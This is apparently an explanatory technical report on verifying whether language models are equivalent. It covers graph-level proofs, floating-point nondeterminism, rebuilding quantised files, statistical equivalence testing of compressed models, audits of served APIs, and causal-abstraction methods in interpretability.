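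linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

Both sides of the rule multiply a by c and add b, but "linear" takes the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The rule applies to any arrays of suitable sizes, so EMERGE can reuse it in later layers.

Matching values only suggest a rule, which EMERGE must check before using. If a rule involves only simple arithmetic or rearranges arrays, Z3 can prove it. Some kernels are opaque, meaning the computation graph does not show what they do internally. For rules that involve these kernels or some other complex operations, EMERGE compares both sides on random inputs. It reports that the two versions are equivalent if their final outputs end up in the same group.

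EMERGE reached this result for five pairs of correct versions. It took between 11 seconds for GPT-2 and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. It used 86 rules, counting a rule again for each model that needed it. Z3 proved 64 of them. The other 22, including rules for attention, only passed random tests, so part of the result is not a proof. A kernel that fails only on rare inputs could pass these tests, though Zhan and colleagues saw no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong result.

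EMERGE also depends on the example input, because it covers only the operations that this input triggers. A model may process very long texts differently, and a short example would not reveal this. Because EMERGE matches weights by their values, the tolerance may also let two slightly different sets count as equal.

In a test on 13 known bugs, EMERGE found 10, while TTrace, a program that compares recorded values directly, found 7. Two of the three bugs EMERGE missed were in code that the example inputs did not run. EMERGE also found eight new problems, and the libraries' developers confirmed all of them. In one, when the user had chosen certain fast kernels, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting that scales the attention scores. In another, vLLM lacked an adjustment that the first Qwen models need for long texts. Zhan and colleagues have not tried EMERGE on models with 200 billion weights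 or more.

### Why the proofs reach such large models

A solver that compares two different ReLU networks has to consider which units are active on which inputs, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. TrainVerify and EMERGE avoid this because the two graphs they compare use the same weights and apply the same operations to matching numbers. If z = z′, then ReLU(z) = ReLU(z′), whether or not the unit is active. The same argument works for softmax, even though softmax can't be divided into a finite number of linear cases. The solver therefore doesn't need to work out what the model does with any particular text.

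The proofs also need intermediate points where the two programs' values match. Without them, the solver would have to prove one enormous equation for the whole computation. Lu and colleagues report that for a deep model, solvers often run out of memory or return no answer on such an equation, even when it covers only a single number in the output.

Relying on matching points makes the test stricter than necessary. Suppose one program doubles a number in one stage and halves it in the next, while the other leaves it unchanged. Their final outputs agree, but TrainVerify would reject the pair if the lineage required the numbers between the two stages to match. EMERGE can also fail on equivalent programs if it does not find the right rules, so a failure to prove equivalence does not show that two programs differ.

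Neither method can prove that a quantised model is equivalent to its original. The two graphs may have the same structure, but their weights differ, so the computed values no longer match after the first layer that uses those weights.

### Why the order of addition matters

Z3 works with real numbers in both methods. For real numbers, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but a computer rounds after each addition. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), gives an extreme example:

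(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals on a computer, keep only a fixed number of leading digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ leaves 10²⁰ unchanged.

The effect also occurs with ordinary numbers. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. If we start with 1 and add the small numbers one at a time, the result rounds back to 1 each time. If we add the small numbers first, we get 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding it to 1 gives about 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

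A program can pass an equivalence proof over real numbers and still not work. For two scores of 1,000, softmax gives exp(1000) / (exp(1000) + exp(1000)) = 1/2. But exp(1000) is too large for FP32, so a program that computes this formula directly produces no usable number. Working programs subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, which does not change the result in exact arithmetic.

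### How other users can change an answer

According to Thinking Machines, the changing order in which the parts of a GPU finish their work is not the main reason answers vary, although it is a common explanation. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits every time.

The main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up all the numbers for one request, but in a small batch, several cores may share a request and then combine their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

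Such a server is deterministic if we count every request it receives as part of its input, but not for a user who knows only their own request.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with four models on mathematics and programming problems, in 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always picked the most probable token, so exact arithmetic would have produced the same answers in every setting. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16.

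| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

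The values for AIME'24 are large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer shifts the accuracy by 3.3 points. Accuracy varies much less on MATH500, which has 500 problems. FP32 made differences rare but did not remove all of them.

### One changed token

A rounding error can change the rest of an answer because each word a model generates becomes part of its input. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model was run on the same text in two settings. In the first, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it generated "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it generated "have". The two runs were then continuing different texts, and the differences between their later predictions no longer came only from rounding.

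Long answers give more opportunities for this. The two DeepSeek models, which write out long chains of reasoning, varied most in answer length. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of their answer lengths for a given problem averaged more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Thinking Machines asked a model the same question 1,000 times, always picking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens.

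### The cost of identical answers

Thinking Machines solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the new kernels took 42 seconds and the standard ones took 26.

Other measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, another library for serving models, reduced the overhead to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) found that, for matrix multiplication alone, batch-invariant kernels could be up to 36.2 times slower than standard ones. The slowdown may also affect users who don't need identical answers. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request required a reproducible answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server produced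 56% fewer tokens per second.

Newer methods are designed to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates tokens with them, checks the tokens with a reproducible calculation, and goes back if any differ. Only requests that need reproducible answers require the check. *CoRun* pads every batch to the same shape while the model generates tokens. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch, so the standard kernels always add in the same order. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in FP32, which makes differences much rarer but doesn't guarantee identical answers.

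Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same bits on a different type of GPU or with a new version of the software. Identical bits are easiest to guarantee when two programs perform the same operations in the same order. Proofs over real numbers can also cover programs that reorganise the calculation, as TrainVerify's plans do, but the results may differ by rounding errors.

### Rebuilding a quantised file

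Exact reproduction can also show where a file came from. Many people run language models on their own computers in quantised form, with the weights stored in fewer bits. Usually someone other than the model's developer made the quantised file. The developer can digitally sign the original weights, but the signature does not show that the quantised file came from those weights. A user could check by repeating the quantisation and comparing the two files bit for bit.

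In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of files in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. For up to 148 of them, the original weights and any data used to guide the quantisation were available. None recorded the full details of the software build that made the files, such as the compiler and its settings.

These details matter because quantisation involves rounding too. The software divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that best fits each block. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. This difference in rounding can change which scale the software picks when two fit almost equally well, and therefore the numbers it stores.

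Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files of Qwen models from four collections. They could rebuild one using only the models' description pages. When they also read the number format of each array from the published files and switched off the combined instruction, they could rebuild seven on a computer with an x86 processor and five on one with an ARM processor. Two of the files that failed on ARM differed from the published ones only in blocks of zeros, which the two processors stored as different bits with the same numerical value, so the weights were exactly the same.

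The eighth file came from an older version of the software, whose results also depend on which instructions the publisher's processor supports. Recomputing the data that guides the quantisation did not work either. The new values typically differed from the published ones by 0.0055%, but using them changed 141 of the 335 arrays in one model. Publishers therefore need to supply this data rather than just the text from which they computed it.

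In a separate test on one model, switching off the combined instruction made the files from both types of processor identical in all four quantised formats tested. The change raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Without such a setting, copies made honestly can differ, and someone could hide changes among the differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that small changes could escape a statistical check if they affect no more than about 0.2% of the weights, and that carefully chosen changes could evade it altogether. An exact match rules out changes made during quantisation, but it doesn't show that the original weights were safe, because harmful weights that are quantised honestly also produce a match.

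## A compressed or remotely served model compared with its original by sampling

Compression changes a model's weights, and companies that serve models remotely usually don't disclose the weights or the software. Proofs that match two computation graphs don't work in either case, so people compare the models' answers on a sample of inputs. Sampling can show that two models differ. It can also support the claim that a difference is small, but only at a stated error rate and for inputs like those in the sample.

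### Changed answers beneath equal accuracy

People usually judge whether a compressed model is as good as its original by comparing their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may fail on the same 20 questions or on entirely different ones. If they fail on entirely different ones, 40 questions change between right and wrong.

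In the audit *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with GPTQ and AWQ. Both methods store weights in 4 bits and use sample texts, called calibration data, to decide how to round them. On 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the GPTQ version averaged 74.28% over five draws of calibration data and the AWQ version averaged 73.70%.

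This gap of 0.58 points is the net result of changes in both directions, since 9.1% of the problems went from right with GPTQ to wrong with AWQ and 8.5% went from wrong to right. In total, 17.66% of the problems switched between right and wrong. If we also count problems that both versions got wrong in different ways, 28.7% of the answers differed.

This was the most extreme of eight comparisons between GPTQ and AWQ. The number of changed problems was about 30 times the number implied by the gap in accuracy, compared with a median of 12.7 times across all eight. In five of the comparisons, drawing different calibration texts changed which method scored higher.

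Singh also analysed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, yet some items had still changed in 128 of them. In the most extreme of these, on 198 geography questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

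People chose to publish these comparisons, so the models in them are not a representative sample of compressed models. Newer versions from one vendor changed a median of 4.8% of items, compared with 13.7% for older versions from hobbyists and other volunteers.

Accuracy also depends on the software that extracts the answers. Singh rescored the same GSM8K responses from one model with a different rule for finding the final number, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same scoring rule for both.

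### A test that can conclude equivalence

If an ordinary significance test finds no evidence of a difference, the models may be equivalent, or the sample may be too small to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference was not significant (p = 0.28), but the data could not rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute.

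A statistical equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large. For two models, let Δ be the true difference in accuracy. Before looking at any results, the tester declares a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The standard procedure, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake, then tests two hypotheses:

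- Δ ≤ −m, so the second model is worse by at least the margin;
- Δ ≥ m, so it is better by at least the margin.

If the tester rejects both null hypotheses at the 5% level, they conclude that Δ lies between −m and m. When the true difference is at least m in either direction, the tester wrongly concludes this at most 5% of the time.

To carry out the test, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for Δ and checks that all of it lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error.

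A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. With enough questions, a tester might find that a compressed model is between 0.2 and 0.6 points worse than its original. Anyone who declared a margin of 2 points would still consider the two models equivalent.

The method comes from drug research, where regulators ask whether a new version of a drug reaches the blood in similar amounts to the old one. Tomek and colleagues cite the usual rule that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Language models have no agreed margin, and a sensible one depends on how the model is used. A drop of 2 points might be harmless in a program that suggests film titles but unacceptable in one that checks prescriptions.

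### How many questions the test needs

Both models answer the same questions, so we can compare them question by question. Score each question −1 if it goes from right to wrong, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in accuracy. If the true difference is close to zero, the variance of a single score is about p, the share of questions that change. With n questions, the standard error of the average is therefore

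SE = √(p/n)

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, so the test succeeds if the observed difference is within m − 1.645·SE of zero. Suppose that the true difference is exactly zero and that we want an 80% chance of success, which statisticians call 80% power. The observed difference may then miss this range 10% of the time on each side. For a normal distribution, this means that the range must extend 1.282 standard errors from zero. So m has to equal (1.645 + 1.282)·SE, which gives

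n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · p / m²

With p = 0.1766 and m = 0.02, the result is about 3,800 questions. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives this formula for paired data.

Singh gets 2,730 questions for the same case because his formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. That allows a 20% chance of missing on each side, or 40% in total, so the power with 2,730 questions is only about 60%. All his sample sizes would need to be about 39% larger to reach 80% power.

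If the true difference were 0.58 points rather than zero, as in the example, the test would need about 5,450 questions. Narrowing the margin from ±2 points to ±1 would quadruple the number needed for a true difference of zero, to about 15,100. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319 problems, too few for any of these tests. With 1,000 problems, the interval for a single pair of models extends 2.2 points to each side, so they would fail the test at ±2 points even if their scores were identical.

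The table shows the number of questions needed for a margin of ±2 points on four benchmarks, using the median share of changed questions in the comparisons Singh collected.

| Benchmark | Questions that change | Needed by Singh's formula | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

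The difficulty of a benchmark does not determine how many questions the test needs. The original models scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU, but compression changed fewer answers on GPQA, so it needs about a third as many questions as MMLU. Comparing the models question by question also greatly reduces the number of questions needed. For MMLU, Singh's formula would require 7,727 questions if the two models' results were treated as unrelated samples.

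Most published comparisons are too small to establish either equivalence or a difference. With a margin of ±2 points, the test confirmed equivalence for 4.9% of the older comparisons and 17.2% of the newer ones. About 69% of the older ones and 78% of the newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

Passing the test shows only that two models have similar accuracy. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B might pass with enough questions, although they would still get different problems right. A developer who cares about individual answers should instead set a limit on the share of answers that change and test whether the true share is below it.

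### What published claims report

Singh also examined 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from official model descriptions or blogs, and three from software vendors' documentation. He excluded one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources had declared a margin in advance. Ten made the claim only in words such as "negligible", and six cited a measured number. None had published the answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison question by question. Three had done so for other tasks.

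Five sources gave too little suitable information to calculate whether their evaluations were large enough for a margin of ±2 points. By Singh's formula, ten of the other eleven sources used large enough evaluations. Only the paper that introduced GPTQ fell short, with 1,838 questions instead of the required 2,010.

No source had reported how many answers changed, so Singh estimated this from similar published comparisons. Across the middle half of those comparisons, the GPTQ paper needed between 1,364 and 4,328 questions, so he left open whether its evaluation was large enough. For 80% power, the range would be about 1,890 to 6,000 questions, and the evaluation was too small even for the low end. The other ten could each detect a difference of 0.9 points or less, so on the same estimates they also meet the stricter requirement. A large enough evaluation must still pass the test, which could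 not be run without a margin.

Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field.

### When the probabilities are visible

Benchmarks reduce each answer to right or wrong. Someone who can run both models can compare the probabilities they give to every possible next token, which reveals differences that the chosen token may hide. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives token t the probability p(t) and the compressed model gives it q(t), the divergence after a given text is

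D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero exactly when the two lists of probabilities are the same. According to Singh, Abhinav Dutta and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers report this measure for compressed models, along with the number of changed answers.

Suppose the original gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models rank the first answer higher, so a program that always picks the most probable answer would behave the same with either. But the divergence is 0.23, and a program that samples from the probabilities would give the second answer four times as often with the compressed model. If the probabilities instead change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top answer changes but the divergence is only 0.0008.

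Small divergences add up over a long answer. The divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, measured on text written by the original. An average of 0.0001 per token gives a total of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as the answer containing an error, then differs between the models by at most √(0.1/2), or about 22 percentage points, though the true difference may be much smaller.

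A tester can only average the divergence over some texts, and that average can be low even when the divergence is large on a few of them.

### When only text is visible

Many services return text without probabilities. An auditor can then send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for language models. They use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets:

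MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the first model, z and z′ are independent answers from the second, E is the average over such answers, and k measures the similarity of two answers.

For a yes-or-no question, let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Suppose the first model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time. Two answers from the first model match with probability 0.82, two from the second with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. It would be zero if both models answered "yes" equally often.

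An MMD estimate from a finite sample is rarely zero. To see how large it can be by chance, the auditor can mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random many times, and calculate the MMD each time. If the original estimate is larger than 95% of these values, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Long answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. They tested this by having models continue the beginnings of 25 Wikipedia texts in five languages for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, the median power against quantised and watermarked versions of five models was 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

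It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a change made for one purpose can be detected with unrelated prompts.

Counting matching positions can fail to distinguish two different models. Suppose one model writes "aa" or "bb" and another writes "ab" or "ba", with equal probability in each case. They never write the same text, but at each position both write "a" half the time. Two answers therefore match at one position on average, whether or not they come from the same model, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and no number of samples would reveal the difference. Other similarity measures make the MMD zero only for identical distributions, but Gao and colleagues found that these measures needed more samples to detect the changes they tested.

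*AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing which tool each model chooses, such as a search engine or a calculator, instead of the wording of its answers. Each prompt has only a few options, so exact matches are common, and the MMD is zero only if both models choose each option with the same frequency. Matching tool choices on these prompts do not show that the models write the same text.

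### Audits of served models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each test on ten samples and required a difference in at least half of them. They flagged 11 services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

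Some of the differences were large. By the MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The answers from Perplexity's version were also less varied. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a watermark, different settings for picking tokens, or a bug. It also did not show that the other 20 services were equivalent to Meta's weights, because it can only detect differences. Concluding equivalence would require a margin for the MMD.

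Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable. It detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance for a test at the 5% level. The MMD between two services running the same model could also be quite large because their software differed. An auditor therefore needs to know how much honest services vary before treating a difference as evidence of a different model.

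A provider might also replace the advertised model for only some requests. There is a financial incentive to do so, since the 16 models tested in *KBF* (2026) cost between $0.05 and $5 per million input tokens in March 2026. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the service's answers as a mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R is that of the cheaper one, and ε is the share of requests that the cheaper one answers. This makes the MMD between P and Q equal to ε² times the MMD between P and R. If the provider replaces 10% of the answers, the MMD is only a hundredth of what it would be for a full replacement.

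TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (October 2026) to detect such mixtures. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model but only one answer per prompt from the service. For each token in an answer, the auditor takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it, then subtracts the average value expected if that model had written the token. The auditor adds up the results over the whole answer and divides by their standard deviation to get the answer's score. For answers by the advertised model, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution around zero. Another model is likely to use some tokens to which the advertised model gives a low probability, which raises the score.

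Honest providers also use different settings, which affect all their answers. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, until the average score is as close to zero as possible. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, which would be about 1 in 740 if the scores followed a normal distribution exactly. The service fails if the count exceeds a limit derived from local copies of the model with 16 to 19 different settings.

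The company tested the method on 26 services that it considered honest. It then simulated dishonest services by mixing local answers from the advertised model with real answers from cheaper or older models. The table shows the results for audits with 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Longest answer | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
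| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

With other substitutes included, the method detected a 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The Qwen3.6-27B answers in the table came from an outside provider. But when they came from the developer's own platform, the method never detected a 10% replacement in the longer answers and detected a 25% replacement only 7% of the time.

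The company also tried two older methods on the short answers: the MMD test and a rank test that *DiFR* (2025) describes. The rank test uses the local model's probabilities to rank one answer from the service among about 100 from a local copy. If both run the same model in the same way, all ranks should be equally likely. Neither method detected a 10% replacement with 200 requests.

This result is consistent with the findings of Gao and colleagues, who looked for changes that affected every answer and counted changed settings as differences. The company had adapted both older methods to tolerate all the settings it considered legitimate, which made the methods less sensitive. As with exact equivalence, the result depends on what counts as the same behaviour. A changed setting matters to a user who needs the original distribution of answers, but it may not matter to one who only wants the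 advertised model.

### What no disagreement can show

If two models give the same answer to all 10,000 prompts in a test, they may still disagree on up to about 0.03% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives a million such prompts a day would answer about 300 of them differently from the original model. The calculation is the same as in the sampling guarantee for learned automata.

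If n prompts produce no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a disagreement. With 10,000 prompts, one disagreement raises the upper limit on the rate from 0.03% to about 0.05%. For long answers, even two copies of the same model may fail such a test, because rounding can vary with the other requests the server is handling.

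As with learned automata, the limit covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. If 1% of a service's users write in a language that the test does not include, the models could disagree on all of their prompts. A larger test with the same languages would not reveal this. A separate sample of 3,000 prompts could limit the disagreement rate in the missing language to 0.1%, but the tester has to know that the language matters.

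A remote service can also change after the test. Gao and colleagues suggest saving some of its answers and comparing them with new ones later, which can reveal a change without access to the weights.

Moore's bound makes it possible to prove that two small machines are equivalent with a finite set of tests, provided a limit on their number of states is known, but a language model has far too many states for this method. Choosing the prompts more cleverly does not always help, because theoretical results show that two models can differ and still agree on every input an efficient tester would find.

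## A network and a simpler account of how it works

Comparing two models' answers reveals little about how either one works. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look inside a network and try to identify the algorithm it uses. Their account may be a short algorithm or a circuit, meaning the part of the network that performs a particular task. They then need to know whether the account matches the network. If the match were exact, anything proved about the account's answers would also hold for the network's.

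### Swapping intermediate results

Two methods can give the same answers and still work differently, so comparing outputs is not enough to test an account of this kind. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also compare what happens when someone changes an intermediate result. In their example, a network adds three digits x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it adds x and y first:

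s = x + y

output = s + z

To test this, we first choose the units of the network that we think hold s. We then run the algorithm and the network on one input, but replace s in each with its value from another input. For the input (4, 5, 6), s is 9. Putting this value into the algorithm's run on (1, 2, 3) changes its output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12 when we copy the chosen units' values from its run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3). Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

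The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the swaps give matching outputs for every pair of inputs, and if the units that hold z pass the same test. Pairing an input with itself changes nothing, so the two systems must also agree on every ordinary input. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer could prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of this small network by checking every pair.

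### The link with bisimulation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as applying the translated intervention to the algorithm.

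Erik Jenner points out in *Research agenda*, a proposal for a general theory of how to simplify computations, that bisimulation has the same form. States a and b of the parity machine both translate to E. If we give either one the input 1 and then translate the resulting state, we get O, the same state we reach by translating first and then giving E the input 1. Inputs play the role here that interventions play in causal abstraction.

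This makes causal abstraction sensitive to how a system computes its answers. A network that adds x and y first is behaviourally equivalent to one that adds y and z first, but the two respond differently when someone swaps their intermediate sums. The translation also goes only from the network to the algorithm, because the algorithm leaves out details of the network and many different networks can share it.

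### What a sample of swaps leaves unproved

The swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) does not distinguish these two networks. If the chosen units hold y + z instead of x + y, the swap gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, as the hypothesis predicts. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network outputs 1 + 12 = 13. The two networks give the same result whenever x and z change by the same amount from one input to the other, which happens in 6.7% of all input pairs.

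A few random swaps would reveal this difference, but thousands could miss a rarer one. A language model accepts too many texts to try every pair, so researchers report the share of sampled swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. As with sampled prompts, even perfect agreement only limits how often similar swaps can fail, and that limit does not apply to swaps between other kinds of text.

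Scores are often well below 100%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that solves its task perfectly but gives the wrong output after some swaps. The algorithm is therefore not a causal abstraction of that network under the mapping tested. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer, on a difficult test of logical inference. BERT answered 88% correctly, and they concluded that it had partly learned the structure of the algorithm used to label the data.

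### Searching for the mapping

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of units. Distributed alignment search is a 2023 method for finding a variable in combinations of units instead. It uses a learned, invertible map to convert a layer's values into new coordinates. Each swap replaces some of these coordinates with those from another input, converts the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the map, so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

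The original method allows the map only to rotate the coordinates. This reflects a common assumption that networks store information along straight lines. A more flexible map could find information stored in other ways, but it could also find variables that the network doesn't use.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit that shows the difficulty. The task is to take two pairs of objects and return true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (p) and whether the second pair matches (q), then compares p with q. The circuit instead computes p and, directly from all four objects, the final answer r, without ever computing q. But q is true exactly when p and r are equal, so a translation can recover q from them, and the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the circuit.

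Setting q to "match" in this circuit requires rewiring it so that r copies p. Some people would say the circuit does not use the algorithm at all if finding q takes such a complicated intervention.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions and without limits on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts. Each layer must have different values for different inputs and be able to lead to every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

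Under these conditions, a layer's values identify the whole input. An unrestricted map can therefore itself compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, then select layer values that make the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested this with maps that were themselves small neural networks. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Anna". They tried to match the algorithm, which decides by the order of the names, to language models with 31 to 410 million weights. These flexible maps succeeded on nearly every swap, even when the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With rotations instead of flexible maps, it came close to a perfect score only when fully trained. A high score with a flexible map therefore does not even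 show that a model can do the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. On the task with two pairs of objects, one proposed algorithm copies the first object and computes the answer from there. Its score stayed near 50% even with the most flexible maps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a more positive conclusion from it. The map shows how to control the network by changing the algorithm's variables, and they regard such control as central to causal explanation. They see little reason to ask for more when the goal is only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs.

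But people usually also want to predict what a system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses the general algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A map built around the shapes and faces alone would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggest that the map should fit how the system works, which may justify using only linear maps for neural networks. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

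### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from English grammar. The gender of a subject does not affect whether the verb is singular or plural, but a linear map can make gender appear to matter.

Suppose one layer contains two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The verb is plural if n is above zero. For both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", n is −1, so the verb is singular. Now describe the layer with the coordinates

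u = g

v = n − 1.5g

For the man, u is −1 and v is 0.5. If we keep v but replace u with the woman's value of 1, converting back gives n = 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 2. The verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it, because the map connects a number that the model doesn't use to one that it does.

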